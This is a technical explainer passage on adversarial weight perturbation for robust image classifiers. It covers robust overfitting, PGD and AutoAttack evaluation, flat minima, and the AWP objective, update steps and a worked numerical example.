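# Adversarial Weight Perturbation in Adversarial Training

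## What is robust overfitting, and how is it measured?

Adversarial training teaches neural networks to classify inputs correctly even when someone has altered them to fool the network. It is the most widely used defence of its kind, but the resulting network resists attacks far better on its training images than on new ones. Late in training, its resistance on new images declines while its resistance on the training images keeps rising. Researchers call this decline robust overfitting. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) proposed one remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*.

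### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly now gets it wrong. The change has to be small enough that a person would still see the same picture, so researchers limit its size, most often by bounding the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual bound there is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower every one of them by up to 8.

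Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training task as a min-max problem. For a training set of $n$ images it reads:

$$\min_{w} \rho(w), \qquad \rho(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_i'), y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\ell$ is a classification loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed alteration of each image that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even in those worst cases. The quantity $\rho(w)$ is the adversarial loss.

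Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks as a function of the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The attack starts from a random point within the bound, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. It then clips back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats:

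$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_w(x^{t}), y)\big)$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the clipping. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, commonly of size 2/255. The trainer then updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the altered images, and the next batch needs a fresh attack against the new weights. Ten attack steps mean ten extra passes forward and backward through the network for every update, which is why adversarial training is slow.

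To test how well PGD approximates the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The local maxima it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better than PGD. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid direction for lowering $\rho(w)$. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, since the networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss on the training set still fell steadily in their experiments. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

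### TRADES, MART and RST

Three variants of adversarial training serve as the usual baselines for newer methods.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image plus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions on the unaltered and altered images, which penalizes any difference between them. Raising $\beta$ increases robustness but reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On an 18-layer network, raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6% and reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 87.0% to 81.7%.

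A network misclassifies some training images even before they are attacked. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, found that leaving these images unaltered during training drastically reduced the final robustness, while leaving the same number of correctly classified images unaltered had little effect. Their method, MART, therefore trains on adversarial examples with a strengthened cross-entropy loss and adds the TRADES penalty, which gets more weight when the network gives less probability to the correct class of the unaltered image.

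Robust self-training (RST) adds data to adversarial training. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar unlabeled images, and then ran TRADES on the combined set. The resulting model reached 62.5% robust accuracy. Ordinary training on the same combined set gave 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% under attack, so the extra images improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

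### PGD-20 and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Many papers report accuracy against PGD-20, the twenty-step version of PGD, because it takes little compute. PGD-20 is also very similar to the attack used in training.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the attack can stall below the highest loss it could reach. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient direction to follow. A defender can cause this by multiplying the network's outputs by a large constant, which doesn't change the predicted classes.

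Croce and Hein's alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy and the other using a loss that doesn't change when the outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the score can never be higher than the score against any one of them. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose outputs involve no randomness. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of them, and more than 10 percentage points below it for 13. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard,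 RobustBench, that lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences.

The choice of attack can change which method looks better. These are the robust accuracies that Wu and colleagues list for the baselines on CIFAR-10, all with large networks of the Wide ResNet type:

| Training method | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.10 | 52.60 |
| TRADES | 56.33 | 53.08 |
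| MART | 58.56 | 51.10 |
| RST (extra data) | 62.60 | 59.53 |

MART scores about 2.5 points higher than plain adversarial training under PGD-20 but 1.5 points lower under AutoAttack. A gain of a point or two measured only with PGD-20 is therefore weak evidence of better robustness.

### The discovery of robust overfitting

Researchers already knew that adversarial training generalizes poorly. According to *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022), Schmidt and colleagues (2018) had trained a model that reached almost 100% robust accuracy on its training set but was much less robust on test data. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter studied how the problem develops over time.

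In one experiment, a Wide ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10 attacks for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and was cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error, the share of images the network gets wrong under attack, fell to 43.2% on the test set shortly after the first cut. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training set kept falling. The best checkpoint, the saved model with the lowest robust test error, was therefore 8.2 percentage points better than the final average. Error on unaltered test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so the overfitting was not visible in ordinary accuracy.

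The same pattern appeared on three other image datasets, with a different perturbation norm, and with TRADES. On CIFAR-100, robust error rose from 71.9% at the best checkpoint to 78.6% at the end of training. When Rice and colleagues continued training a published ImageNet model, its robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, though with large swings between epochs.

The timing of robust overfitting suggested that the learning-rate drop might cause it. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules. Robust error rose more gradually, but it still rose late in training under all of them, and the best checkpoint was worse each time than with the abrupt drop. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they started at a rate of 0.01, and robust error began to rise before any drop. This suggests that long training at a low rate is a more likely cause than the abrupt drop itself. The cause remained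 unsettled for years. In the 2026 version of *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang still found no satisfying account of the mechanism in earlier work.

Rice and colleagues then tried the standard methods for reducing overfitting on a smaller network, the 18-layer PreAct ResNet-18. The simplest is early stopping, which means setting aside some training images, measuring robustness on them during training, and keeping the model that does best. With 1,000 images set aside, this gave a test error within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint. The other methods penalize large weights (ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularization), mask out patches of the images (cutout), blend pairs of images (mixup) or add unlabelled images.

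| Remedy | Robust test error, end of training (%) | Robust test error, best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| ℓ1 regularization | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| ℓ2 regularization | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 47.1 | 40.2 |

None of the remedies beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Combining them with early stopping gained at most 0.4 points, except for extra unlabelled images, which lowered the error at the best checkpoint to 40.2%. With those images, though, the error then varied so much from epoch to epoch that its average at the end was no better than with early stopping.

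Early stopping also put earlier progress in doubt, because plain adversarial training, stopped early, reached 42.3% robust error against the same attack under which TRADES had reported 43.4%. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* points out that the released TRADES code already stopped one epoch after the learning-rate drop, so early stopping alone cannot explain why plain training caught up. The two groups also used different settings, including a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of 0.0002 for TRADES and 0.0005 for Rice and colleagues. Some of the improvement credited to a better algorithm or to early stopping may therefore have come from tuning. The near-tie itself seems real, since plain adversarial training and TRADES are half a point apart in the AutoAttack column above.

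### The gap, and the two ways it can shrink

The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and ended with robust accuracy of 84% on the training set and 43% on the test set, a gap of 41 points. They report a corresponding gap of under 10 points for standard training, which uses unaltered images.

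Robust overfitting is measured separately from this gap, as the fall in test robustness from the best checkpoint to the last. For the same kind of network under PGD-20, Wu and colleagues report 52.8% at the best checkpoint and 44.4% at the last. Undoing that decline would recover only about 8 points of the 41-point gap, so most of the gap comes from training robustness that kept rising without any benefit to new images.

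Whether one measures accuracy or loss can also change how severe robust overfitting appears and how well a remedy seems to work. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that the adversarial loss on test images overfits more severely than the robust error does. The loss rose to around 4, compared with about 2.3 for guessing evenly among ten classes, mainly because of very large losses on images that the network already got wrong. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give less confident answers, reduced this rise in the loss without a similar reduction in robust error.

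Because the gap is a difference, it can shrink from either end:

$$\text{narrowing of the gap} = \text{fall in training robustness} + \text{rise in test robustness}$$

Someone who deploys the network benefits only from the rise in test robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned to give the same answer for every image. No attack can change such a network's answer. With ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time on both the training and test sets, so the gap between its training and test robustness is zero.

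Early stopping is a less extreme case. Wu and colleagues put training robustness at about 60% when training stops near epoch 100, and the best checkpoint that Rice and colleagues obtained with the same architecture had a test robustness of about 53%. The two figures come from separate runs, so the comparison is approximate:

| PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Training robustness (%) | Test robustness (%) | Gap (points) |
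|---|---|---|---|
| After 200 epochs | 84 | 43 | 41 |
| Stopped near epoch 100 | 60 | 53 | 7 |
| Same answer for every image | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Stopping early narrows the gap between training and test robustness by 34 points. With further training, the network would have gained about 24 points of training robustness and lost 10 points of test robustness. Wu and colleagues compared plain adversarial training, early stopping, TRADES, MART and RST on this architecture. Early stopping had the smallest gap of the five, but not the highest test robustness.

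## Why was the loss in weight space suspected?

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang tried to explain the gap by studying the weight loss landscape, which is how the adversarial loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values. They took the idea from ordinary training, where researchers had long suspected that a network generalizes better when its weights can shift a little without raising the training loss much.

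### Flat and sharp minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones, as Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) recount in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. The usual argument is that a network at a flat minimum can be described with fewer digits per weight, because rounding its weights barely changes the loss. According to the theory of minimum description length, models that take fewer bits to describe generalize better.

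A more common explanation uses a picture. Imagine the loss as a curve over a single weight. The test images are a different sample from the training images, so their loss curve has roughly the same shape but sits slightly to one side. Training finds the bottom of the training curve, at $w^*$, and on the test curve that point lies a little way up the slope. If the shift is $s$ and the curvature at the bottom is $\lambda$, then

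$$L_{\text{test}}(w^*) \approx L_{\text{train}}(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$$

A shift of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss if the curvature is 1, and 0.5 if the curvature is 100. In a real network, each principal direction in weight space has its own curvature. These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) plotted the training loss and test error surfaces for a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100. The surfaces looked alike but did not line up. Ordinary training had stopped near the edge of the low-loss region. Averaging the weights from several points along the training path gave a point nearer the centre, with slightly higher training loss but lower test error.

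Keskar and colleagues had earlier compared six networks trained on batches of 256 examples with the same networks trained on batches containing a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was similar, but large batches lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. The researchers measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a tiny box around the trained weights, and it was roughly 10 to 200 times greater for the large-batch networks. Even for those networks, the loss rose steeply in only a small share of directions, around 5% of the space in their example.

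Some researchers question whether flatter minima generalize better. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimization often ended in sharper minima than networks trained without them, yet generalized better. A link between flatness and generalization in adversarial training therefore has to be tested separately.

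### Conflicting evidence before 2020

There was little evidence about the loss in weight space under adversarial training. In June 2020, *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues) still described the subject as unaddressed, although a few earlier papers had touched on it, with conflicting results.

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) found a connection between the loss's curvature in weight space and vulnerability to attack in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, once with batches of 16 and once with batches of 2,048. Both versions classified about 77% of unaltered test images correctly, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue on the training set, a measure of curvature, was 0.64 for the small-batch version and 80 for the large-batch version. Under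 a one-step attack, the small-batch version kept 30% accuracy and the large-batch version 4%. Adding a few epochs of adversarial training to other networks lowered their curvature. But the researchers warned that curvature in the weights and sensitivity to the input have no necessary connection, and gave a simple least-squares model as a counterexample.

In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found no connection between robustness and the shape of the loss in weight space. They compared two networks of the same design. The ordinarily trained network had 0% accuracy under attack, and the adversarially trained one had 44.7%. Both loss surfaces looked wide and flat in weight space. They differed clearly only when the researchers varied the input instead of the weights.

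In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) expected adversarial training to flatten the loss landscape but found that it became sharper. But they took a network already trained on CIFAR-10, made one adversarial example for each training image, and trained the network for another 200 epochs on the original and adversarial images together, rather than using the usual min-max training. They acknowledged that starting from a trained network might itself lead to sharper minima.

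### How Wu and colleagues plot the landscape

Wu and colleagues move the trained weights $w$ along a random direction $d$ and record the adversarial loss at each distance $\alpha$:

$$g(\alpha) = \rho(w + \alpha d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_{w+\alpha d}(x_i'), y_i\big)$$

A curve that stays low as $\alpha$ moves away from zero indicates a flat landscape.

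A fixed length for $d$ can be misleading, because the size of a network's weights can be arbitrary. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 doesn't change any output. A step of fixed length is then small relative to the first layer's weights and large relative to the second's, so two classifiers with identical outputs can appear to have different sharpness.

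Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, showed how badly this can mislead. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with small and large batches and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked flatter. When they switched on weight decay, the large-batch solution looked flatter instead, although small batches gave better test accuracy both times. The plots were reflecting the size of the weights. Their remedy, filter normalization, rescales the random direction separately for each filter, the group of weights that produces one output channel:

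$$d_{l,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{l,j}}{\|d_{l,j}\|_F}\,\|w_{l,j}\|_F$$

Here $w_{l,j}$ is filter $j$ of layer $l$, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a filter's squared entries. With $\alpha = 0.1$, every filter moves by a tenth of its norm. In Li and colleagues' normalized plots, the large-batch solutions were modestly sharper, in line with their higher test error.

Wu and colleagues adopted this normalization and, for adversarial training, also reran PGD on the displaced network at every value of $\alpha$, so that each adversarial example was made for those weights. They write that Prabhu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues had instead made one set of adversarial examples on the original network and reused it for every displacement. An example that is the worst case for $w$ is generally not the worst case for $w + \alpha d$. The loss curve from fixed examples therefore meets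 the true curve at $\alpha = 0$ and lies on or below it elsewhere, which makes the landscape look too flat.

The size of the error is easy to compute in a one-weight model that Liu and colleagues use as an illustration. The loss is $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, the input is $x = 1$, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.6. If the trained weight is $\theta = -0.5$, the worst input is 0.4. If the weight then moves to $\theta = 1$, the worst input becomes 1.6, with a loss of 1.78. Reusing the old adversarial input gives a loss of 0.91, which misses about half of the adversarial loss.

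This error explains less of the earlier disagreement than Wu and colleagues suggest. Fixed examples could hide a difference between two networks, which might explain Yu and colleagues' result. But Yu and colleagues say their weight-space plot follows Li and colleagues' settings, and they mention no adversarial inputs for it. The error cannot explain why Prabhu and colleagues saw sharper landscapes after adversarial training, since it makes landscapes look flatter. Both groups also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, whereas Wu and colleagues asked whether, among adversarially trained networks, those with flatter landscapes have smaller gaps.

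The plots seem stable. Ten random directions gave curves of similar shape, and two-dimensional plots, which vary the weights along two random directions at once, agreed with those curves. A two-dimensional plot took about four days per network on one graphics card, compared with two hours for a single curve.

### Sharpness and the gap grow together

Wu and colleagues first tracked the PreAct ResNet-18 that ended with a 41-point gap through its training. Its best checkpoint came at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate. The gap was small and the landscape flat until then, but afterwards the gap widened and the landscape grew sharper with each plotted checkpoint.

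The learning-rate cut could have caused both changes, so results with other schedules are useful evidence. When the rate fell smoothly along a cosine curve, the gap passed 10 points after about epoch 120. When the rate rose until epoch 80 and then fell linearly to zero, the gap didn't pass 10 points until around epoch 175. Both times, the landscape sharpened at about the time the gap widened. The two also moved together in two larger networks, on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and with a bound on the Euclidean (L2) size of the input perturbation. On SVHN, test robustness peaked around epoch 10, long before the first cut.

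They then compared training methods on the same architecture. TRADES, MART, RST and early stopping were not designed to flatten the loss landscape in weight space, but all of them gave flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than plain adversarial training. The flatter a method's landscape was, the smaller its gap.

This is a correlation, and Wu and colleagues judged it from the shape of the curves, though later researchers measured flatness numerically. Robustness on the training images also rises after the best checkpoint, so the sharpening could be a by-product of fitting those images more closely. The comparison across methods involves only five networks, which differ in loss function, data and training length.

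Early stopping had the flattest landscape of the five but not the highest test robustness. Wu and colleagues attributed this to its low training robustness and concluded that a flatter landscape improves test robustness only if training robustness is also high. A useful method would therefore have to keep the landscape flat while training continued.

### A proof for logistic regression

If sharpness explains why adversarial training has a larger gap than ordinary training, adversarial training should produce sharper landscapes. In *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this for a linear classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$ and loss $\log(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x))$.

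They bound the L2 length of the input perturbation by $\epsilon$. The worst perturbation then points straight at the decision boundary and lowers $y\,w\cdot x$ by $\epsilon\|w\|$, so no approximate attack is needed. The adversarial loss of one example is

$$\ell_\epsilon(w) = \log\big(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x + \epsilon\|w\|)\big)$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the attacked model gives to the wrong class, and let $u = \epsilon w/\|w\| - yx$. The gradient with respect to the weights is $p\,u$, and differentiating again gives the Hessian:

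$$\nabla^2 \ell_\epsilon = p\,\frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|}\left(I - \frac{ww^\top}{\|w\|^2}\right) + p(1-p)\,uu^\top$$

The proof now assumes that training has brought the gradient to zero for every single example, with $u = 0$. The last term disappears. The condition also implies $y\,w\cdot x = \epsilon\|w\|$, which makes $p$ exactly one half, and leaves

$$\nabla^2 \ell_\epsilon = \frac{\epsilon}{2\|w\|}\left(I - \frac{ww^\top}{\|w\|^2}\right)$$

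The curvature is zero along $w$ and $\epsilon/(2\|w\|)$ in every direction perpendicular to it. Yamada and colleagues also assume that models trained with different bounds have about the same weight norm, which they justify by filter normalization. Under that assumption, the curvature grows in proportion to $\epsilon$.

The assumption about the gradient is very restrictive. If $u = 0$ for every example, then $yx$ is the same vector for all of them, so each class consists of a single repeated point at distance $\epsilon$ from the boundary, which is not true of any real dataset. If the model separates the classes by more than $\epsilon$ and its weights keep growing, the gradient can also approach zero because $p$ does, but then the curvature vanishes too. Yamada and colleagues use this second case in a companion theorem, which shows that training on random noise leaves the landscape flat at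 the minimum. The contrast between the two theorems therefore comes partly from their different assumptions. Without either assumption, the general Hessian still has its first term, which is absent in ordinary training and, at fixed weights, grows with $\epsilon$.

The experiments give firmer support. On handwritten zeros and ones, the three largest Hessian eigenvalues of the linear model rose almost in a straight line with $\epsilon$, while random noise of the same size barely changed the landscape. That task is so easy that there was hardly any gap to explain. On CIFAR-10, Yamada and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with increasing bounds, and the landscape sharpened as the gap widened:

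| Bound $\epsilon$ in training | Training robustness (%) | Test robustness (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.0 | 93.9 | 5.1 |
| 4/255 | 81.9 | 69.7 | 12.2 |
| 8/255 | 63.8 | 51.0 | 12.8 |
| 12/255 | 50.8 | 36.7 | 14.1 |
| 16/255 | 47.6 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

Liu and colleagues likewise found sharper minima at larger bounds.

### Worst cases for one image and for a whole batch

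Adversarial training already prepares the network for worst-case inputs. To explain what a worst case in the weights could add, Wu and colleagues describe an input perturbation as a "local" worst case. The attacker alters each image to raise the loss on that image, and the change doesn't affect the loss on any other. In the formula for $\rho(w)$, each image has its own maximum inside the sum.

All the images share the same weights, so a change to the weights that raises the loss on one image may lower it on another. The most damaging change is therefore the one that most increases the average loss over the batch. Wu and colleagues call this a "global" worst case, although the weights still move only a short distance. The maximum over weight changes is taken outside the sum over images, and swapping it with the maxima over the inputs would give a different problem. They expected training the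 network to keep its loss low under such a change to flatten the loss landscape directly and thereby narrow the gap.

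## How does adversarial weight perturbation work, step by step?

Adversarial weight perturbation adds one step to each update of adversarial training. After PGD has altered the images, the trainer moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most raises the loss on the batch. It then computes the gradient at these perturbed weights and uses it to update the original weights.

### The objective

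Wu and colleagues had concluded that a flat landscape improves test robustness only when training robustness is also high. Their objective therefore contains both the adversarial loss $\rho(w)$ and the amount by which this loss rises when the weights move by $v$. The sum simplifies:

$$\rho(w) + \big[\rho(w+v) - \rho(w)\big] = \rho(w+v)$$

Because $\rho(w)$ cancels, the trainer never has to measure flatness. Minimizing the loss at the shifted weights covers both parts. For $v$, Wu and colleagues take the most harmful shift within a small set $\mathcal{V}$, which gives the full problem:

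$$\min_{w}\,\max_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\,\rho(w+v)$$

Here $\rho(w+v)$ is the average, over all the training images, of the highest loss that an allowed alteration of each image can cause in the shifted network.

Raising $\rho(w)$ shrinks the bracketed term but increases the first term by the same amount, so it doesn't lower the objective. One peer reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* had objected that training could shrink the bracketed term this way, and suggested penalizing the absolute or squared difference instead. The set $\mathcal{V}$ also includes $v = 0$, so the maximum can never be lower than $\rho(w)$, and pushing the maximum down keeps $\rho(w)$ down as well.

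The objective does permit a trade-off. It favours weights with a slightly higher $\rho(w)$ if the loss rises less around them. Suppose $v$ may have length at most $r$, and $w$ lies at a minimum where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is $\lambda$. Then

$$\max_{\|v\|\le r} \rho(w+v) \approx \rho(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2$$

The extra term has the same form as the one in the argument for flat minima, where the test loss curve was shifted sideways from the training curve by a distance $s$. Unlike $s$, which was unknown, $r$ is chosen by the trainer, and doubling it quadruples the penalty for the same curvature.

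The maximum over $v$ cannot be swapped with the maxima over the inputs, because the average over images comes between them. Taking the maximum over $v$ inside the average would give each image its own shifted weights, and the result would be at least as high, and usually higher.

### How far the weights may move

An input perturbation has one fixed bound for every pixel value. For the weights, Wu and colleagues set a separate limit in each layer $l$, in proportion to the size of that layer's weights:

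$$\|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\|$$

With $\gamma = 0.005$, a layer's weights can change by up to half a percent of their norm. Typical weights differ in size between layers, so no single absolute limit would suit every layer.

The second reason for using a relative limit is that ReLU networks can be rescaled without changing their outputs. If two consecutive layers each have norm 1, an absolute limit of 0.01 lets each change by 1%. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged, but the same limit then allows changes of 0.1% and 10%. With the relative limit, a shift $(v_1, v_2)$ is allowed before the rescaling exactly when $(10v_1, v_2/10)$ is allowed after it, and the two shifted networks compute the same function. The worst shift therefore raises the loss by the same amount in the original and rescaled networks.

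Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested a limit of this kind on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. They halved or doubled the weights and biases of every convolutional layer. This barely changes the network's outputs, because each of these layers feeds into batch normalization, an operation that standardizes the scale of the layer's output. They then searched for the largest rise in adversarial loss within the relative limit:

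| Version of the network | Largest rise in loss within the limit | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.48 | 1,990 |
| Weights halved | 6.50 | 7,936 |
| Weights doubled | 6.49 | 505 |

The rise in loss hardly changed, while the eigenvalue, which doesn't correct for scale, went up or down about fourfold.

The limit doesn't remove every symmetry. In a ReLU network, you can also multiply the weights into a single unit by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10 without changing the network's output. That changes each filter's share of the layer's norm, and so how far the other filters can move relative to their own size. The filter normalization in Wu and colleagues' plots sets the scale separately for each filter, whereas AWP sets it only by layer.

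Wu and colleagues' formulas don't specify how to treat biases or batch-normalization parameters. In their flatness measurements, Stutz and colleagues treated each layer's biases as a separate layer and left the batch-normalization parameters unchanged.

### One training update

Wu and colleagues use the name AT-AWP for plain adversarial training combined with AWP. With the default settings, it processes each batch of $m$ images as follows.

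1. PGD-10 attacks the images using the current weights $w$, as in plain adversarial training.
2. A backward pass gives $g_l$, the gradient of the average loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights of layer $l$.
3. The weights of each layer move uphill along this gradient. Only its direction matters, because the layer's own norm and a step size $\eta_2$ set the distance:

$$v_l = \eta_2\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}$$

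4. If $v_l$ is longer than $\gamma\|w_l\|$, a projection shortens it to that length without changing its direction.
5. A second backward pass, on the same attacked images, gives the gradient at the shifted weights $w+v$.
6. The trainer removes the shift and applies this gradient to the original weights, with learning rate $\eta_3$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta_3 \,\nabla \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'), y_i\big)$$

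Normalizing the gradient within each layer is as necessary as the relative limit. When one layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold, the first layer's gradient becomes ten times smaller and the second layer's ten times larger. A step proportional to the raw gradient would therefore mostly change layers that happen to have small weights.

The default step size is $\eta_2 = \gamma$, so a single step ends exactly at the limit and the projection changes nothing. For several weight steps, Wu and colleagues divide $\gamma$ by the number of steps, so together the steps cover at most the same distance. The projection therefore has an effect only if the step size is larger than these defaults.

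Wu and colleagues write the last step as an update from $w+v$, after which $v$ is subtracted. A reviewer called the addition and subtraction redundant, and they do cancel for plain gradient descent. In a program, though, the network has to hold the shifted weights while it computes the second gradient. If the optimizer also updates the weights before $v$ is subtracted, weight decay acts on $w+v$ instead of $w$, but the difference is tiny because in each layer the norm of $v$ is at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the norm of the weights.

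### A worked example

This example uses a single-layer classifier with two weights, $w = (2, 1)$, and no bias. The loss is $\log(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x))$. The one training input is $x = (1,1)$, with label $y = +1$, and the attacker may change each of its numbers by up to $\epsilon = 0.5$. The learning rate is 0.1. The limit on the weight perturbation is $\gamma = 0.1$, far larger than in practice, so that its effect is visible.

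Both weights are positive, so the attacker raises the loss most by lowering both inputs, which gives $x' = (0.5, 0.5)$. The score $w\cdot x'$ is 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. The model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.182, and the gradient with respect to the weights is minus this probability times $x'$, or $-(0.091, 0.091)$. The loss therefore rises fastest when both weights fall by equal amounts.

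The norm of $w$ is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$, so the shift may have length 0.224, and $v = -(0.158, 0.158)$. At the shifted weights, $(1.842, 0.842)$, the score on the attacked input is 1.342, the loss is 0.232, and the probability of the wrong class is 0.207. The gradient there is $-(0.104, 0.104)$. Using it to update the original weights gives $(2.0104, 1.0104)$. Plain adversarial training, which uses the first gradient, would give $(2.0091, 1.0091)$. If the trainer forgot to remove the shift, the first weight would end at 1.852, and the update would make the model worse.

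With a single input, AWP makes the step 14% longer but leaves its direction unchanged. Adding a second input, $(-1, 1)$ with label $-1$, shows the effect on a batch. The attacker changes this input to $(-0.5, 1.5)$, and the model now misclassifies it. The weight shift that most raises the average loss is $v = (-0.096, 0.202)$, which increases the second weight instead of reducing it.

| Weights used | Loss on first input | Loss on second input | Average |
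|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.201 | 0.974 | 0.588 |
| One shift for both inputs | 0.192 | 1.206 | 0.699 |
| A separate shift for each input | 0.232 | 1.208 | 0.720 |

The shared shift lowers the loss on the first input because raising the loss on the second increases the average more. The last row takes the maximum over $v$ inside the average, and the result is higher, as expected. AWP also changes the direction of the update, because the misclassified input contributes a larger share of the gradient at the shifted weights. It raises the first weight by 0.022 and lowers the second by 0.048, compared with 0.020 and 0.042 in plain adversarial training.

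### Where the procedure is approximate

Wu and colleagues solve both inner maximizations empirically, with no guarantee of getting close to the true maximum. PGD is already imperfect, and the default procedure takes three further shortcuts.

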